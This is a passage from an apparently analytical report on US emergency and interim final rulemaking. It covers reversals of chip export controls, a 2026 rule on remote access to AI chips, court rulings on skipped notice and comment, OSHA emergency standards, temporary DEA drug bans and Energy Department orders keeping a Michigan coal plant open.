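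Sacks's argument at least concerned the restriction's effects, whereas the magnets and the 15% payment had nothing to do with whether the chips might reach a supercomputer. The government published no finding that this risk had fallen. The licence requirement stayed in place, so the government could stop the sales again by refusing licences. The licences did not restore Nvidia's earlier position, because Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia described its sales of the chip that autumn as insignificant. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed its policy more openly by publishing a final rule. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved applications to sell the more powerful H200 class of chips in China to case-by-case review.

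**Chip-design software.** In late May 2025 BIS sent letters to Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, the dominant suppliers of chip-design software, requiring them to get licences to supply it to customers in China. Synopsys suspended its financial forecasts. BIS withdrew the letters with immediate effect on July 2, about 40 days after sending the first ones.

BIS sent the letters during a dispute over Chinese exports of rare earth minerals. It withdrew them days after the two governments confirmed an arrangement under which China would approve more of those exports and the United States would lift its countermeasures. This is the clearest trade bargain of the three reversals. If officials imposed the restriction mainly to gain leverage, it makes little sense to ask whether they later corrected a mistake. They may also have believed that the software posed a military risk, in which case they gave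 up protection against that risk in exchange for minerals.

A company on the Entity List could often keep buying American goods through a subsidiary that was not on the list. To prevent this, BIS published an interim final rule on September 30, 2025, that automatically extended the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned, in total, by one or more listed companies. The rule covered far more than chips, but it affected the chip trade because many Chinese technology companies are on the list.

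BIS suspended the rule 41 days later. Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed at the end of October that the United States would pause it for a year while China paused new controls on rare earths. In its Federal Register notice (2025), BIS estimated that exporters would submit 245 fewer licence applications during the year-long pause and promised to keep evaluating national security interests. The notice does not mention the agreement with China or identify any fault in the rule.

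The same notice set the restriction to return automatically on November 10, 2026. This is an unusual use of an expiry date, because it applied to the relief rather than the restriction. Just before the deadline, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) extended the suspension to January 10, 2027, without reporting what a year of evaluation had found. China renewed its own suspension of controls on 16 American entities for the same two months. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry describing this as carrying out the results of trade talks, and DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) likewise treats the American extension as part of the truce.

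The automatic return prevents officials from abandoning the rule merely by forgetting about it. But exporters have to prepare for a restriction that may return every few months, and whether it does seems to depend on the state of the negotiations.

### The November 2026 rule on data centres abroad

By late 2026, the danger that had motivated the Diffusion Rule was back in the news. US officials suspected Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Singapore company supplied Chinese customers with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Commerce had been late to restrict sales to Megaspeed. Within days, on November 16, BIS released a new interim final rule.

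The scandal probably affected the timing more than the content. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had already reported that a rule was close to completion and could help the department answer its critics. Commerce had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, and the House had passed a bill to control remote access, so officials had known about the problem long enough to take comments on a proposal. Buyers might have rushed to order chips during the comment period, but they already had a reason to do that because the rule was "long-awaited."

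The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets out two main restrictions. The more novel one requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if the supplier knows that the centre will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. It also applies if the centre starts serving such customers after receiving the chips. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores just under 16,000, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. Operators have to add up the capacity of linked data centres. Systems that recommend products or posts for online shops and social media are exempt.

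The other restriction is a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if suppliers meet reporting requirements. The Diffusion Rule had also limited exports to all five countries, so BIS has returned to part of the earlier policy while leaving out Portugal, Poland and many other countries where the case for restriction was weaker. This supports the view that the Diffusion Rule was too broad, but it also suggests that dropping the whole rule in May 2025 left a real hazard unaddressed for 18 months.

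BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power is not an export. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that the new rule narrows that position without fully reversing it. The licence requirement applies to the chips and their intended use, so BIS does not have to classify each rental as an export. This gives the rule a firmer legal basis than the letter to Anthropic, which in practice restricted access to a running model. But Morrison Foerster warns that the rule also contains "contestable assertions" about the legal status of data centres that served Chinese companies in the past. An operator that relied on the earlier advice could be accused over its past conduct.

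It may also be hard to know whom to persuade. According to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security [BIS], 2026), the National Security Council and the Treasury wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen BIS issue a rule it had not written. Comments go to BIS, which may not be free to change the terms. Foreign governments can apply pressure more directly. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Singapore began studying the details at once.

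The rule took effect on November 19. Shipments already in transit have a conditional 30-day reprieve, and data centres already serving the restricted customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. BIS had announced no amendments by early December.

### What delayed compliance and later comment corrected

The 120-day delay before exporters had to comply with the Diffusion Rule let the new administration stop the rule before its country limits blocked any sales, although companies had already spent time and money preparing. The H20 letter gave Nvidia no such delay, and the company could not recover its losses when the government reversed its decision.

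Delaying compliance suits a hazard that builds up slowly, such as the growth of computing power in foreign data centres, but would be useless against a flaw that attackers can exploit today. The delay also weakens the case for skipping public comment. BIS could have used those 120 days to take comments on a proposed Diffusion Rule, and buyers would have had little more opportunity to stockpile, since exporters could keep shipping under the old requirements until May 15 anyway. But a proposal would have left the final decision to the next administration, which may be why BIS did not issue one.

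Formal comments do not appear to have corrected any of these restrictions. Commerce abandoned the Diffusion Rule before the comment period ended. In both notices suspending the affiliates rule, BIS said that it had not considered the comments it received and would save them for later rulemaking. The H20 and chip-design letters had no comment stage. Instead, chief executives, foreign leaders and trade negotiators privately persuaded the government to change its decisions. A small cloud company in Malaysia can send a comment but cannot get a meeting with the President, so it has to hope that a larger company or its own government shares its complaint.

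Comments have a somewhat better chance of influencing the November 2026 rule. They are due by January 19, 2027, and existing data centres have until about February 17 to get their licences. If commenters show that the threshold covers harmless customers, BIS will have four weeks to raise it before those data centres must comply or risk losing access to more chips. But exporters to the five named countries must already comply. The usual rulemaking requirements also don't oblige BIS to answer the comments, because Congress exempted export controls from them.

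## How US courts have treated interim final rules

Most regulations lack the exemption that export controls have, so an agency that restricts AI under another statute normally has to take comments first or show good cause for skipping them. Courts have cancelled several interim final rules because the agency did not convince them that there was an emergency. However, an agency can often avoid such a ruling by replacing the interim rule with a final one before the court decides.

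### How common these rules are

Agencies published 1,177 major rules between January 20, 2013 and January 20, 2025, according to GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026). About a tenth of them (116) were interim final rules, which agencies issued without first publishing a proposal. The share was roughly 15% from 2003 to 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service, citing a 2012 GAO audit. The practice does not seem to have grown, even though agencies used it heavily during the COVID-19 pandemic.

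Agencies claimed good cause for 82 of the 116 rules (71%), often giving more than one reason. They said taking comments first would be contrary to the public interest for 75 rules, impracticable for 53 and unnecessary for 13. For most of the other rules, agencies relied on different exceptions in the APA or on statutes that let them skip comment. GAO did not assess whether any of the good cause claims was justified, so its figures don't measure how often agencies faced an actual emergency.

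Agencies now almost always ask for comments afterwards. They did so for 115 of the 116 rules, compared with 63% of the major rules issued without a proposal in the 2012 audit. The public commented on 109 of the 115. Agencies later reissued 52 of the interim rules as final rules and, for 49 of them, documented that they had considered the comments. GAO did not count how often the comments changed the rule.

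The other 64 interim rules, or 55%, had no final version, so GAO could not tell whether the agencies had addressed the comments. Some of these cases are probably harmless. Thirty of the 116 rules concerned a pandemic loan programme that has since closed, which leaves the agency little reason to finalise them. But interim final rules have no automatic end date, unlike emergency workplace standards, which a separate statute limits to about six months. A company under a lasting restriction could therefore wait years for an answer to its comment.

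The period GAO covered ends on the day President Trump returned to office. Hart-Curran and Kranz cite a count by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, which found that the new administration skipped notice and comment for about 31% of its final rules through July 2025. That share is not obviously unusual, since the 2012 audit found 35% for major rules and 44% for other rules. The new administration may still have different reasons for skipping comment, but neither count measures reasons.

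### How a court tests a claimed emergency

A court looks at the reasons the agency published with the rule. It decides for itself what the good cause exception means, but it gives more weight to the agency's findings of fact. The agency needs evidence that following the ordinary procedure would cause a specific harm, and it must have acted quickly. The Congressional Research Service cites decisions holding that delays of six to eight months undermined an agency's claim of urgency. In *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), however, the Supreme Court accepted the two months the health department had spent preparing a COVID-19 rule.

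In *Mack Trucks v. EPA* (2012), only one company, the truck maker Navistar, faced an urgent problem. It had chosen a technology that did not meet the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) nitrogen oxide limit of 0.20 grams per horsepower-hour. The D.C. Circuit (2013) later recounted that Navistar kept selling its engines by using saved emission credits. In late 2011, Navistar warned EPA that the credits would not cover the 2012 model year. On January 31, 2012, EPA issued an interim final rule that allowed manufacturers to sell engines emitting up to 0.50 grams if they paid a penalty. Jenner & Block's *D.C. Circuit Vacates U.S. EPA Interim Final NOx Rule* (2012) gives the penalty as $1,919 per engine.

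In *Mack Trucks, Inc. v. EPA*, competitors that had invested in a compliant technology sued, and the court vacated the rule in June. Judge Brown wrote that EPA had met none of the statutory criteria for good cause. If EPA's argument had succeeded, an agency could have skipped comment whenever a new regulation caused a manufacturer some economic hardship, as most new regulations do.

Three months later, after taking comments, EPA issued a final rule with higher penalties, according to a separate opinion of the D.C. Circuit (2013). This suggests that the first penalty was too low, a mistake that Navistar's competitors had good reason to point out. The final rule also failed in court. FleetOwner's *EPA loses final legal battle over Navistar's EGR engines* reports that EPA had not given adequate notice of a significant change in when manufacturers could use the penalties. The ruling hardly mattered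 by then, because Navistar had announced that it was switching technologies.

*Sorenson v. FCC* (2014) concerned a fund that the Federal Communications Commission runs to pay for captioned telephone calls for people with hearing loss. Demand was growing fast, and in January 2013 the commission issued interim rules to discourage unnecessary use, for example by pressing providers to charge at least $75 for a phone instead of giving it away. It argued that the fund might otherwise run out of money. The court agreed that the rate of spending was concerning but called it "hardly a crisis". The commission had not shown that the money would run out before it could finish taking comments. The court also rejected the $75 charge in the final rules because the commission still lacked evidence for it after the comment period.

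The government won in *Jifry v. FAA* (2004). In January 2003 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) issued rules under which the FAA would revoke the certificate of any pilot the TSA judged a security threat. The agencies said that a comment period could leave dangerous people with valid certificates, creating an imminent hazard to aircraft, people and property. Two Saudi pilots who lost their American certificates sued. The D.C. Circuit found good cause to skip the comment period because of the risk of further attacks using aircraft after September 11, 2001. The judges reviewed the classified intelligence on the two pilots in private and found it sufficient.

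A danger to life is more persuasive than a danger to a company's sales or a public fund. But the court in *Jifry* was also lenient. It accepted a general threat without requiring proof of a particular plot, and it allowed the agencies to skip notice and comment 16 months after the attacks. Other courts have rejected general appeals to public safety. Courts have also held that COVID-19 justified skipping comment for some rules but not for others.

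### Whether later comment cures the defect

Some courts used to doubt that comments submitted after a rule took effect were worth much, because officials tend to defend a policy they have announced. These courts upheld the final rule only if the agency could show that it had kept an open mind. Other courts gave such comments no weight.

The Supreme Court rejected both approaches in *Little Sisters of the Poor v. Pennsylvania* (2020). In 2017 three federal departments had issued interim final rules that let more employers refuse, on religious or moral grounds, to cover contraception in their health plans. The departments took comments and adopted final rules a year later with almost no changes. Pennsylvania and New Jersey argued that the final rules were invalid because there had been no comment period before the interim rules. The Court disagreed, because the interim rules had contained everything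 that a proposal must contain and the public had been able to comment before the final rules took effect. It also held that the APA does not require an agency to prove that it has an open mind. The Court did not decide whether the departments had good cause to issue the interim rules without taking comments first.

An agency that never takes comments is in a weaker position, because courts have widely held that a complete failure to take any is not harmless if there is any uncertainty about its effect. This standard is stricter on agencies than the D.C. Circuit's approach to the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, where the company had to show that an earlier hearing would have helped.

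A final rule can also end a lawsuit over the interim one. In July 2025 EPA issued an interim final rule giving steel mills until April 2027 to meet several air pollution standards. It claimed good cause because some original deadlines were close and the mills could not meet them. Environmental groups sued that month. In October the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the rule, according to Bloomberg Law's *Green Groups Lose Bid to Halt Deadline Extension for Steel Rule* (2025). It also refused to cancel the rule without full argument because the merits were "not so clear as to warrant summary action", as quoted in E&E News' *Court spurns enviro bid to toss steel industry break*. On December 3 EPA answered the comments and issued a final rule with the same deadlines.

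The court ruled in July 2026, a year after the groups had sued. Judge Rao (2026), in *Clean Air Council v. Environmental Protection Agency*, wrote that the final rule had superseded the procedural challenge. Even if EPA had lacked good cause, the court could no longer give the groups any useful relief. EPA's argument about mills that could not comply in time resembles its losing argument in *Mack Trucks*, but the court decided that case in 2012, before EPA had a replacement ready. Another case, over deadlines for oil and gas producers, ended even sooner, when the court declared the challenge to that interim rule moot on the day EPA published the final one.

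Hart-Curran and Kranz object that an agency can use this sequence to avoid a ruling on whether it acted lawfully. This is a fair criticism, because the steel mills had five months of relief under a rule whose legality no court ever decided. But the groups did benefit from the final rule, because EPA had to answer their comments and the court examined its reasons in detail. EPA explained, for example, that it had based one limit on incomplete data from the best-performing mills. Judge Rao found this reasonable and upheld the new deadlines. The sequence is worst for people whom an interim rule harms before the final rule corrects it, since the APA does not let them recover damages.

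An agency can also reverse its own rule without a court order. In July 2025 EPA delayed the standards for coke ovens, saying that the industry could not meet them. By October it had decided that companies would not face significant immediate difficulties, and it withdrew the delay. The next month the President used a separate power to exempt every coke oven facility for two years, saying that the standards required unproven technology. So an agency's quick correction may not last if another official can restore the same policy under a different power.

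### The Administrative Conference's advice

The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that recommends improvements to government procedure, has long advised agencies to take comments after issuing a rule under the good cause exception. In 1995 it recommended that they also publish a response to significant criticism along with any changes. The Conference thought that if an agency did all this, courts should generally not cancel the revised rule just because the agency lacked good cause at the start. The Supreme Court reached a similar result in 2020 in *Little Sisters*.

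The Conference returned to the subject in December 2024. It favours interim final rules for urgent matters and, for uncontroversial ones, a "direct final rule", which the agency withdraws if anyone objects. It cannot enforce its advice. GAO's figures suggest that agencies ask for comments much more consistently than they answer them. Courts give agencies a reason to answer comments and issue a final rule, because doing so protects them from a procedural challenge, but that incentive is weak when nobody has sued.

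### Cancelling part of a rule

In February 2026 the Justice Department issued an interim final rule on appeals in deportation cases. The Board of Immigration Appeals' backlog had grown from about 37,000 to about 203,000 appeals in ten years. Under the rule, the board would dismiss each appeal unless a majority of its members voted within ten days to hear it. Most people would have ten days to appeal instead of 30 and would lose any argument they left out of their first filing. The department relied on the APA's exceptions for procedural rules and for foreign affairs, and did not claim good cause.

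Five legal aid organisations sued on February 26. Judge Randolph Moss of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia issued a final decision in *Amica Center for Immigrant Rights v. Executive Office for Immigration Review* (2026) ten days later, the day before the rule was due to take effect. He could decide this quickly because the claim about the missing comment period was a narrow question of law that he could answer from the rule itself. He also noted that if he waited, the department might make the case moot by issuing a final rule.

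Judge Moss cancelled automatic dismissal, the ten-day deadline and the loss of unraised arguments because they clearly had a serious effect on people's rights or interests and worked together. He left in place a 20-day schedule for written arguments, limits on extensions and changes to how the board prepares its records. These parts arguably concerned only the board's own procedures, and the organisations had not shown that these parts alone would cause irreparable harm. The department had made the rule easier to divide by including a severability clause, which keeps the rest of a rule in force if a court strikes down one part.

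He also rejected the foreign affairs argument. The department had claimed that faster deportations would discourage illegal migration and help the United States work with other countries. The judge replied that, by that reasoning, almost any immigration regulation would qualify. In his view, the exception covers only rules that clearly and directly involve the conduct of international relations.

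Partial cancellation leaves people to work out which rules still apply. The Immigrant Legal Resource Center published a guide, *New BIA Procedural Rules*, to help them do this. The government's appeal could also restore the cancelled parts.

### Remedies since *Trump v. CASA*

Until 2025, a single district judge could often stop the government from enforcing a policy against anyone in the country. In *Trump v. CASA*, a case about birthright citizenship, the Supreme Court held that federal courts probably have no power to issue such universal injunctions. An injunction may go no further than needed to give the plaintiffs complete relief. But the Court did not decide whether judges can cancel an agency's rule for everyone under the APA.

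| Remedy | Effect on the rule | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary injunction | The government may not enforce it while the case continues | The plaintiffs, and others only if helping the plaintiffs requires it |
| Stay under section 705 of the APA | The court postpones its effective date | Potentially everyone, though the government argues that *CASA* limits this too |
| Vacatur | The court cancels all or part of it | Everyone covered by the cancelled part |
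| Return to the agency without vacatur | It stays in force while the agency repairs it | People the rule protects, while the plaintiffs wait |

In *Amica*, Judge Moss cancelled parts of the rule for everyone. He did not need to decide how *CASA* affects stays, but he cited a D.C. Circuit opinion under which *CASA* does not control them. Some judges and scholars argue that the APA never gave courts the power to cancel a rule for people who have not sued. If the Supreme Court agreed, a small AI company would have to bring its own lawsuit or join a class action to benefit from a ruling that a larger company won.

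A court deciding whether to leave a defective rule in force considers how serious the defect is and how much disruption cancelling the rule would cause. It can leave the rule in force even when the agency took no public comments. In 2002 the D.C. Circuit left a sugar subsidy programme in place because farmers had already ploughed under their crops to take part. The same approach could suit an AI restriction if cancelling it would let companies release a model that nobody could recall.

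A court can give a narrower remedy if the agency's only mistake was to skip the 30 days that normally pass before a rule takes effect. Two appeals courts have suspended a rule for the missing 30 days and then let it take effect in full.

### What this means for an AI rule

Suppose an agency used an ordinary regulatory statute to ban the release of AI models vulnerable to a certain kind of jailbreak. Its best evidence would be test results showing what the jailbreak lets people do, and reasons to think someone would use it within the few months a comment period takes. A general warning that AI is becoming dangerous would probably fail for lack of a specific harm, as would a bare conclusion like the one in Lutnick's June letter. An agency that had known about the flaw for half a year would also struggle. The agency would not have to publish the jailbreak, because the judges could read that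 part of the evidence in private, as they did in *Jifry*.

The agency might also argue that proposing a rule would make people hurry to act before it took effect. Courts accepted this argument for the price controls of the 1970s because companies can change prices overnight. In *Tennessee Gas Pipeline v. FERC* (1992), the D.C. Circuit rejected it for construction projects, which take a long time to plan and build. Copying a model's weights is more like changing a price, since people can download them within hours of hearing about a proposed ban, while building a data centre is more like laying a pipeline. Chip orders fall in between, and the agency would need evidence that buyers could get more chips before the rule took effect.

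If the agency relied on competition with China instead, it would need the foreign affairs exception. Under Judge Moss's test, a rule about models sold in the United States would probably not qualify. The federal appeals court in New York has used a looser test, under which a rule qualifies if taking comments would have clearly undesirable international consequences. An agency might meet that test if a proposal would reveal foreign intelligence.

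When a court rules on good cause, it decides whether the agency had to act before taking comments, not whether the restriction was a mistake. It can cancel a restriction on a dangerous model because the agency explained the urgency poorly, or find a real emergency behind a rule that covers too many models. A company that thinks the agency got the facts wrong or made the rule too broad has to argue separately that the rule is arbitrary. That usually takes longer than the ten days in *Amica*, because the court has to examine the evidence.

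Procedure can also slow a correction the agency itself wants to make. Even a rule that relaxes a restriction normally needs notice and comment, as *Mack Trucks* shows, and an agency cannot skip comment just by declaring its own rule unlawful. If it discovers after two weeks that its AI rule covers harmless models, it may therefore need to claim good cause again to narrow the rule quickly. It could avoid this problem by setting out in the original rule what a developer must show to get an exemption and which official can grant one, because granting an exemption would then apply the rule without amending it.

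## Emergency rules that expire by law: workplaces, drugs and electricity

An agency that issues an interim final rule can leave it in force for years without answering the public's comments. Congress has written deadlines into a few other emergency powers. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) can impose a workplace safety standard immediately but has six months to issue a permanent one. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) can ban a drug for two years while it considers a permanent ban. The Department of Energy can make a power plant keep running, usually for no more than 90 days at a time if the plant pollutes. The 90-day limit is the shortest of the three but has done the least to end mistaken orders, because the department can reissue them.

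| | Workplace standard | Temporary drug ban | Electricity order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Workers face "grave danger" from a harmful substance or new hazard, and the standard is necessary to protect them | The ban is necessary to avoid an "imminent hazard to the public safety" | An emergency, such as a shortage of electricity or a sudden increase in demand |
| Notice beforehand | None | 30 days | None |
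| Time limit | Six months to issue a permanent standard | Two years, plus one more if a permanent ban is under consideration | 90 days if the order may conflict with environmental law, with no cap on renewals |
| Route to court | Straight to a federal appeals court, within 60 days | No direct challenge, but a defendant can contest the ban in a criminal case | A request for rehearing by the department, then a federal appeals court |

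### Workplace standards before 2021

Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, an emergency standard stays in effect until a permanent one replaces it. The Act requires OSHA to issue the replacement within six months but does not specify what happens if OSHA misses that deadline.

OSHA issued nine emergency standards between 1971 and 1983. Nobody challenged the ones on asbestos (1971), vinyl chloride (1974) and the pesticide DBCP (1977), and OSHA replaced each with a permanent standard after about six months. Vinyl chloride is a gas that is used to make plastics and can cause liver cancer, and the deadline helped to correct an emergency limit that was too weak. OSHA lowered the limit from 50 parts per million to 1 part per million in the permanent standard.

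The other six standards were challenged in court, and only one, on the chemical acrylonitrile, survived intact. In *Florida Peach Growers v. Department of Labor* (1974), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cancelled a standard on how soon farm workers could enter fields after spraying. It held that "grave danger" means a danger of incurable, permanent or fatal harm, but OSHA had mostly shown that workers fell ill and recovered.

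The same court blocked a second asbestos standard in 1984. OSHA had cut the limit from 2 fibres per cubic centimetre of air to 0.5, estimating that six months at the lower limit would save at least 80 lives. OSHA had extrapolated this number from older studies, and the judges thought such an uncertain estimate needed public comment. They also thought OSHA could get much of the benefit by enforcing its existing rules on respirators. In 1986, after taking comments, OSHA set the limit even lower, at 0.2. The judges had good reason to distrust the estimate, but workers spent two more years under a limit that OSHA eventually found far too high.

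### The vaccine-or-test rule

OSHA did not issue another emergency standard until 2021. On November 5 of that year it required employers with at least 100 workers to make their staff either get vaccinated against COVID-19 or wear masks and take weekly tests. The rule covered about 84 million people, though it exempted those who worked at home, alone or entirely outdoors. OSHA estimated that it would save more than 6,500 lives in six months.

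The Fifth Circuit suspended the rule the next day. In a longer opinion on November 12, it called the rule a "one-size-fits-all sledgehammer" that barely accounted for differences in risk between workplaces. It also doubted that there was an emergency, partly because OSHA had taken almost two months to write the rule after President Biden announced it.

Other employers and states had sued elsewhere, so a judicial panel assigned all the cases to one appeals court chosen at random, the Sixth Circuit in Cincinnati, which revived the rule on December 17. On January 13, 2022, in *NFIB v. OSHA*, the Supreme Court suspended it again by six votes to three. This was 69 days after the rule's publication and before OSHA had begun enforcing the testing requirement.

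The majority reasoned that Congress had told OSHA to regulate occupational dangers, but people could catch COVID-19 at home, at school or at a sports event. The majority said OSHA could still protect workers whose jobs put them at special risk, such as those in particularly crowded workplaces. The three dissenting justices replied that the virus spreads where people share indoor space for hours, and that most workers cannot choose whom they share it with.

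The Court therefore corrected what it saw as a mistake about legal authority. It did not find that OSHA had overestimated the deaths, and it declined to weigh lives saved against the cost to employers. OSHA withdrew the emergency standard on January 26, more than three months before the six-month deadline, and never issued the narrower kind of rule the majority had described.

The deadline did matter for another standard, the emergency COVID-19 protections for healthcare workers that OSHA issued in June 2021. Six months later OSHA had not finished a permanent version, so it withdrew almost all of the protections, even though it still considered the danger serious and the Omicron variant was driving infections to record levels. The main risk of a strict deadline is that a rule will end because the agency has run out of time.

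### Temporary drug bans and kratom

The DEA mostly uses temporary bans against synthetic drugs, because chemists can alter a banned drug slightly to produce a legal one. A temporary ban puts the substance in Schedule I, the strictest legal category, which makes selling or possessing it a federal crime. The DEA must publish its plan and its reasons at least 30 days beforehand. It must also consider the views of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), but it does not have to take public comments.

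A temporary ban is hard to challenge once it begins. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court said that a person facing criminal charges could argue that the ban was invalid. A seller who thinks the DEA is wrong must therefore either stop selling or risk prison to get a ruling. In *United States v. Spain* (1987), a federal appeals court overturned a conviction involving MDMA, or ecstasy, because the Attorney General had never properly given the DEA the power to impose temporary bans. The DEA had treated its MDMA ban as valid since 1985.

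The 30-day notice period can give people time to find a mistake before a ban starts. On August 31, 2016 the DEA announced a temporary ban on the two main active chemicals in kratom, a Southeast Asian tree. People use its leaves as a stimulant, for pain and to ease opioid withdrawal. The ban could have started on September 30. The DEA cited 660 calls to poison centres over six years and 15 deaths between 2014 and 2016. Critics answered that most of those who died had also taken other drugs, and that 660 calls was not many for such a widely used product.

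More than 140,000 people signed a petition to the White House, and 51 members of the House of Representatives asked the DEA to wait. Scientists studying kratom as a source of safer painkillers warned that a Schedule I listing would hinder their research. On October 13, six weeks after announcing the plan, the DEA withdrew it. The agency asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to speed up a scientific evaluation and invited public comments, receiving more than 23,000.

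Later evidence suggests that the proposal was too broad but not baseless. HHS recommended a permanent ban in 2017, then withdrew the recommendation in 2018 because it found the evidence too weak. But a federal study of overdose deaths in 2016 and 2017 found kratom in 152 people, and medical examiners listed it as a cause of death for 91 of them. Nearly all of those 91 had also taken other drugs. In July 2025 the FDA recommended controls on concentrated products containing one of the two chemicals, and said it was not targeting ordinary kratom leaf.

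Kratom had many users who were willing to protest, and many had a legal product to defend. A newly invented drug seldom has either. The same notice also wouldn't suit an AI restriction when a flaw has to stay secret. But the kratom case shows how much people can contribute in a few weeks when an agency publishes its evidence, even without a formal right to comment.

The two-year limit has also prompted new decisions, sometimes by Congress rather than the DEA. In February 2018 the DEA temporarily banned all chemical relatives of fentanyl as a class, including ones that nobody had yet made. Critics objected that some might be harmless or even useful as medicines. When the ban was about to expire in 2020, Congress extended it and ordered a study of its effects. Congress extended it several more times before making it permanent in July 2025. Legislators at least had to vote on the ban, but some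 extensions lasted only weeks, which left little time to reconsider its scope.

### Seven orders for one coal plant

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, passed in 1935, lets the Secretary of Energy order almost any temporary change to the electricity system. PJM's *FPA 202(c) Temporary Connection and Exchange of Facilities during Emergency* (2024) reproduces the Department of Energy's regulations, which define an emergency as an "unexpected inadequate supply of electric energy". Poor planning can also lead to an emergency, but the department then expects the utility to arrange a solution so that the utility does not need a continuing order.

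Congress added the 90-day limit in 2015. For each renewal, the department must consult the federal agency responsible for the environmental rule at issue and must normally include the conditions that agency thinks necessary. No outside body has to agree that the emergency still exists.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026), the department used the power for 39 events between 2000 and October 1, 2026, including 23 related to weather. Some orders were very short. During a September 2023 heat wave, the department let 17 generating units in Texas exceed pollution limits for four hours on each of two days.

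Consumers Energy planned to close its J.H. Campbell coal plant in western Michigan on May 31, 2025. *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026) notes that state and federal regulators had already found that the grid did not need the plant. Eight days before that date, Energy Secretary Chris Wright ordered the company to keep the plant available until August 21. Utility Dive reported that his department relied on a forecast by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid. NERC had found an elevated risk of outages in the region that summer.

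Wright issued a second order in August 2025 and has kept renewing it. The seventh order, from November 13, 2026, runs until February 12, 2027, according to Planet Detroit's *Federal energy officials order Campbell coal plant to keep running through February* (2026).

The evidence for an emergency weakened. The Regulatory Review's *The Energy Department Is Trying to Rewrite the Federal Power Act* (2026) notes that NERC lowered the region's risk to "normal" for the summer of 2026. The regional grid operator, MISO, found in its annual auction that it had enough generating capacity until spring 2027, according to States Newsroom's *Nessel vows another challenge as DOE issues 6th order keeping Campbell plant* (2026). Wright still renewed the order in August. For the November renewal, he cited winter storms (Dwyer, *New federal order keeping Michigan coal plant open cites winter storms*, 2026).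 He had to give a current reason when the order came up for renewal, but he did not have to show anyone else that the reason was good enough.

The department has a serious argument about the longer term. When it renewed the order in 2025, it pointed to dozens of reliability alerts that MISO had issued that summer and to a shortage it expected to last for years. In a study that July, it projected that US electricity demand would grow by 101 gigawatts by 2030, about half from data centres. If power companies closed plants as planned, the country could have 817 hours of shortages a year, up from about 8. A retired coal plant is also hard to bring back. But the department presented the 817-hour figure as a measure of how much growth the grid could not support, and did not expect grid operators to let such shortages happen. A possible shortage in 2030 is a reason to plan new supply, and there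 was time to do that through the ordinary process.

Consumers Energy reported that keeping Campbell open had cost it $259 million by the summer of 2026, after subtracting the $239 million it had earned from the plant, according to States Newsroom. That is more than $640,000 a day. By November the company said it had spent more than $300 million, according to Walton (2026), in *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*. In May, however, the company's own lawyer told judges that the net cost was only $43 million, according to Canary Media. The higher figures are more credible because they fit the company's earlier reports. Earthjustice's *Trump Administration Issues a Third Sham Emergency Order* cites a company estimate of more than $615,000 a day for the first four months. Earthjustice is challenging the orders, but the estimate comes from an earnings report.

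Federal regulators have allowed Consumers Energy to recover the cost from electricity customers across MISO's northern and central regions, so the company has less reason to fight the orders than the customers who pay for them.

### A ruling sixteen months later

Objectors first had to ask the department for a rehearing and could sue only once it refused or let 30 days pass. The Department of Energy's *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (2025), its detailed reply to objections against the first order, came out on September 8, 2025, 18 days after that order expired. The department took until January 2026 to answer objections to the second order, which had expired in November. Anyone can also email comments, but according to the Department of Energy's *DOE's Use of Federal Power Act Emergency Authority*, these do not limit what the Secretary may do.

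Each renewal is a new decision that opponents have to challenge separately. By August 2026 Dana Nessel, Michigan's attorney general, had filed five requests for rehearing and four court petitions. Her request about the fourth order was about 90 pages long.

Michigan, two other states and environmental groups sued over the first order in July 2025. The D.C. Circuit vacated it on September 11, 2026, almost 16 months after Wright issued it and more than a year after it expired. Courts can hear an otherwise moot case when the order expires too soon to be fully litigated and is likely to recur. *Court Rules Against Trump Order to Keep Costly Michigan Coal Plant Running* (Gearino, Gopal and Lavelle, 2026) reports that all three judges agreed with the outcome.

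The court held that section 202(c) covers a risk of substantial harm that needs immediate action from the department rather than from the states. The Climate Litigation Database's *People of the State of Michigan v. U.S. Department of Energy* quotes the court's finding that "the mere possibility of an electricity supply shortfall" was not enough. The department had not specified how severe the shortfall might be, how likely it was, or when and where it would happen. The states are mostly responsible for planning for enough electricity in future years.

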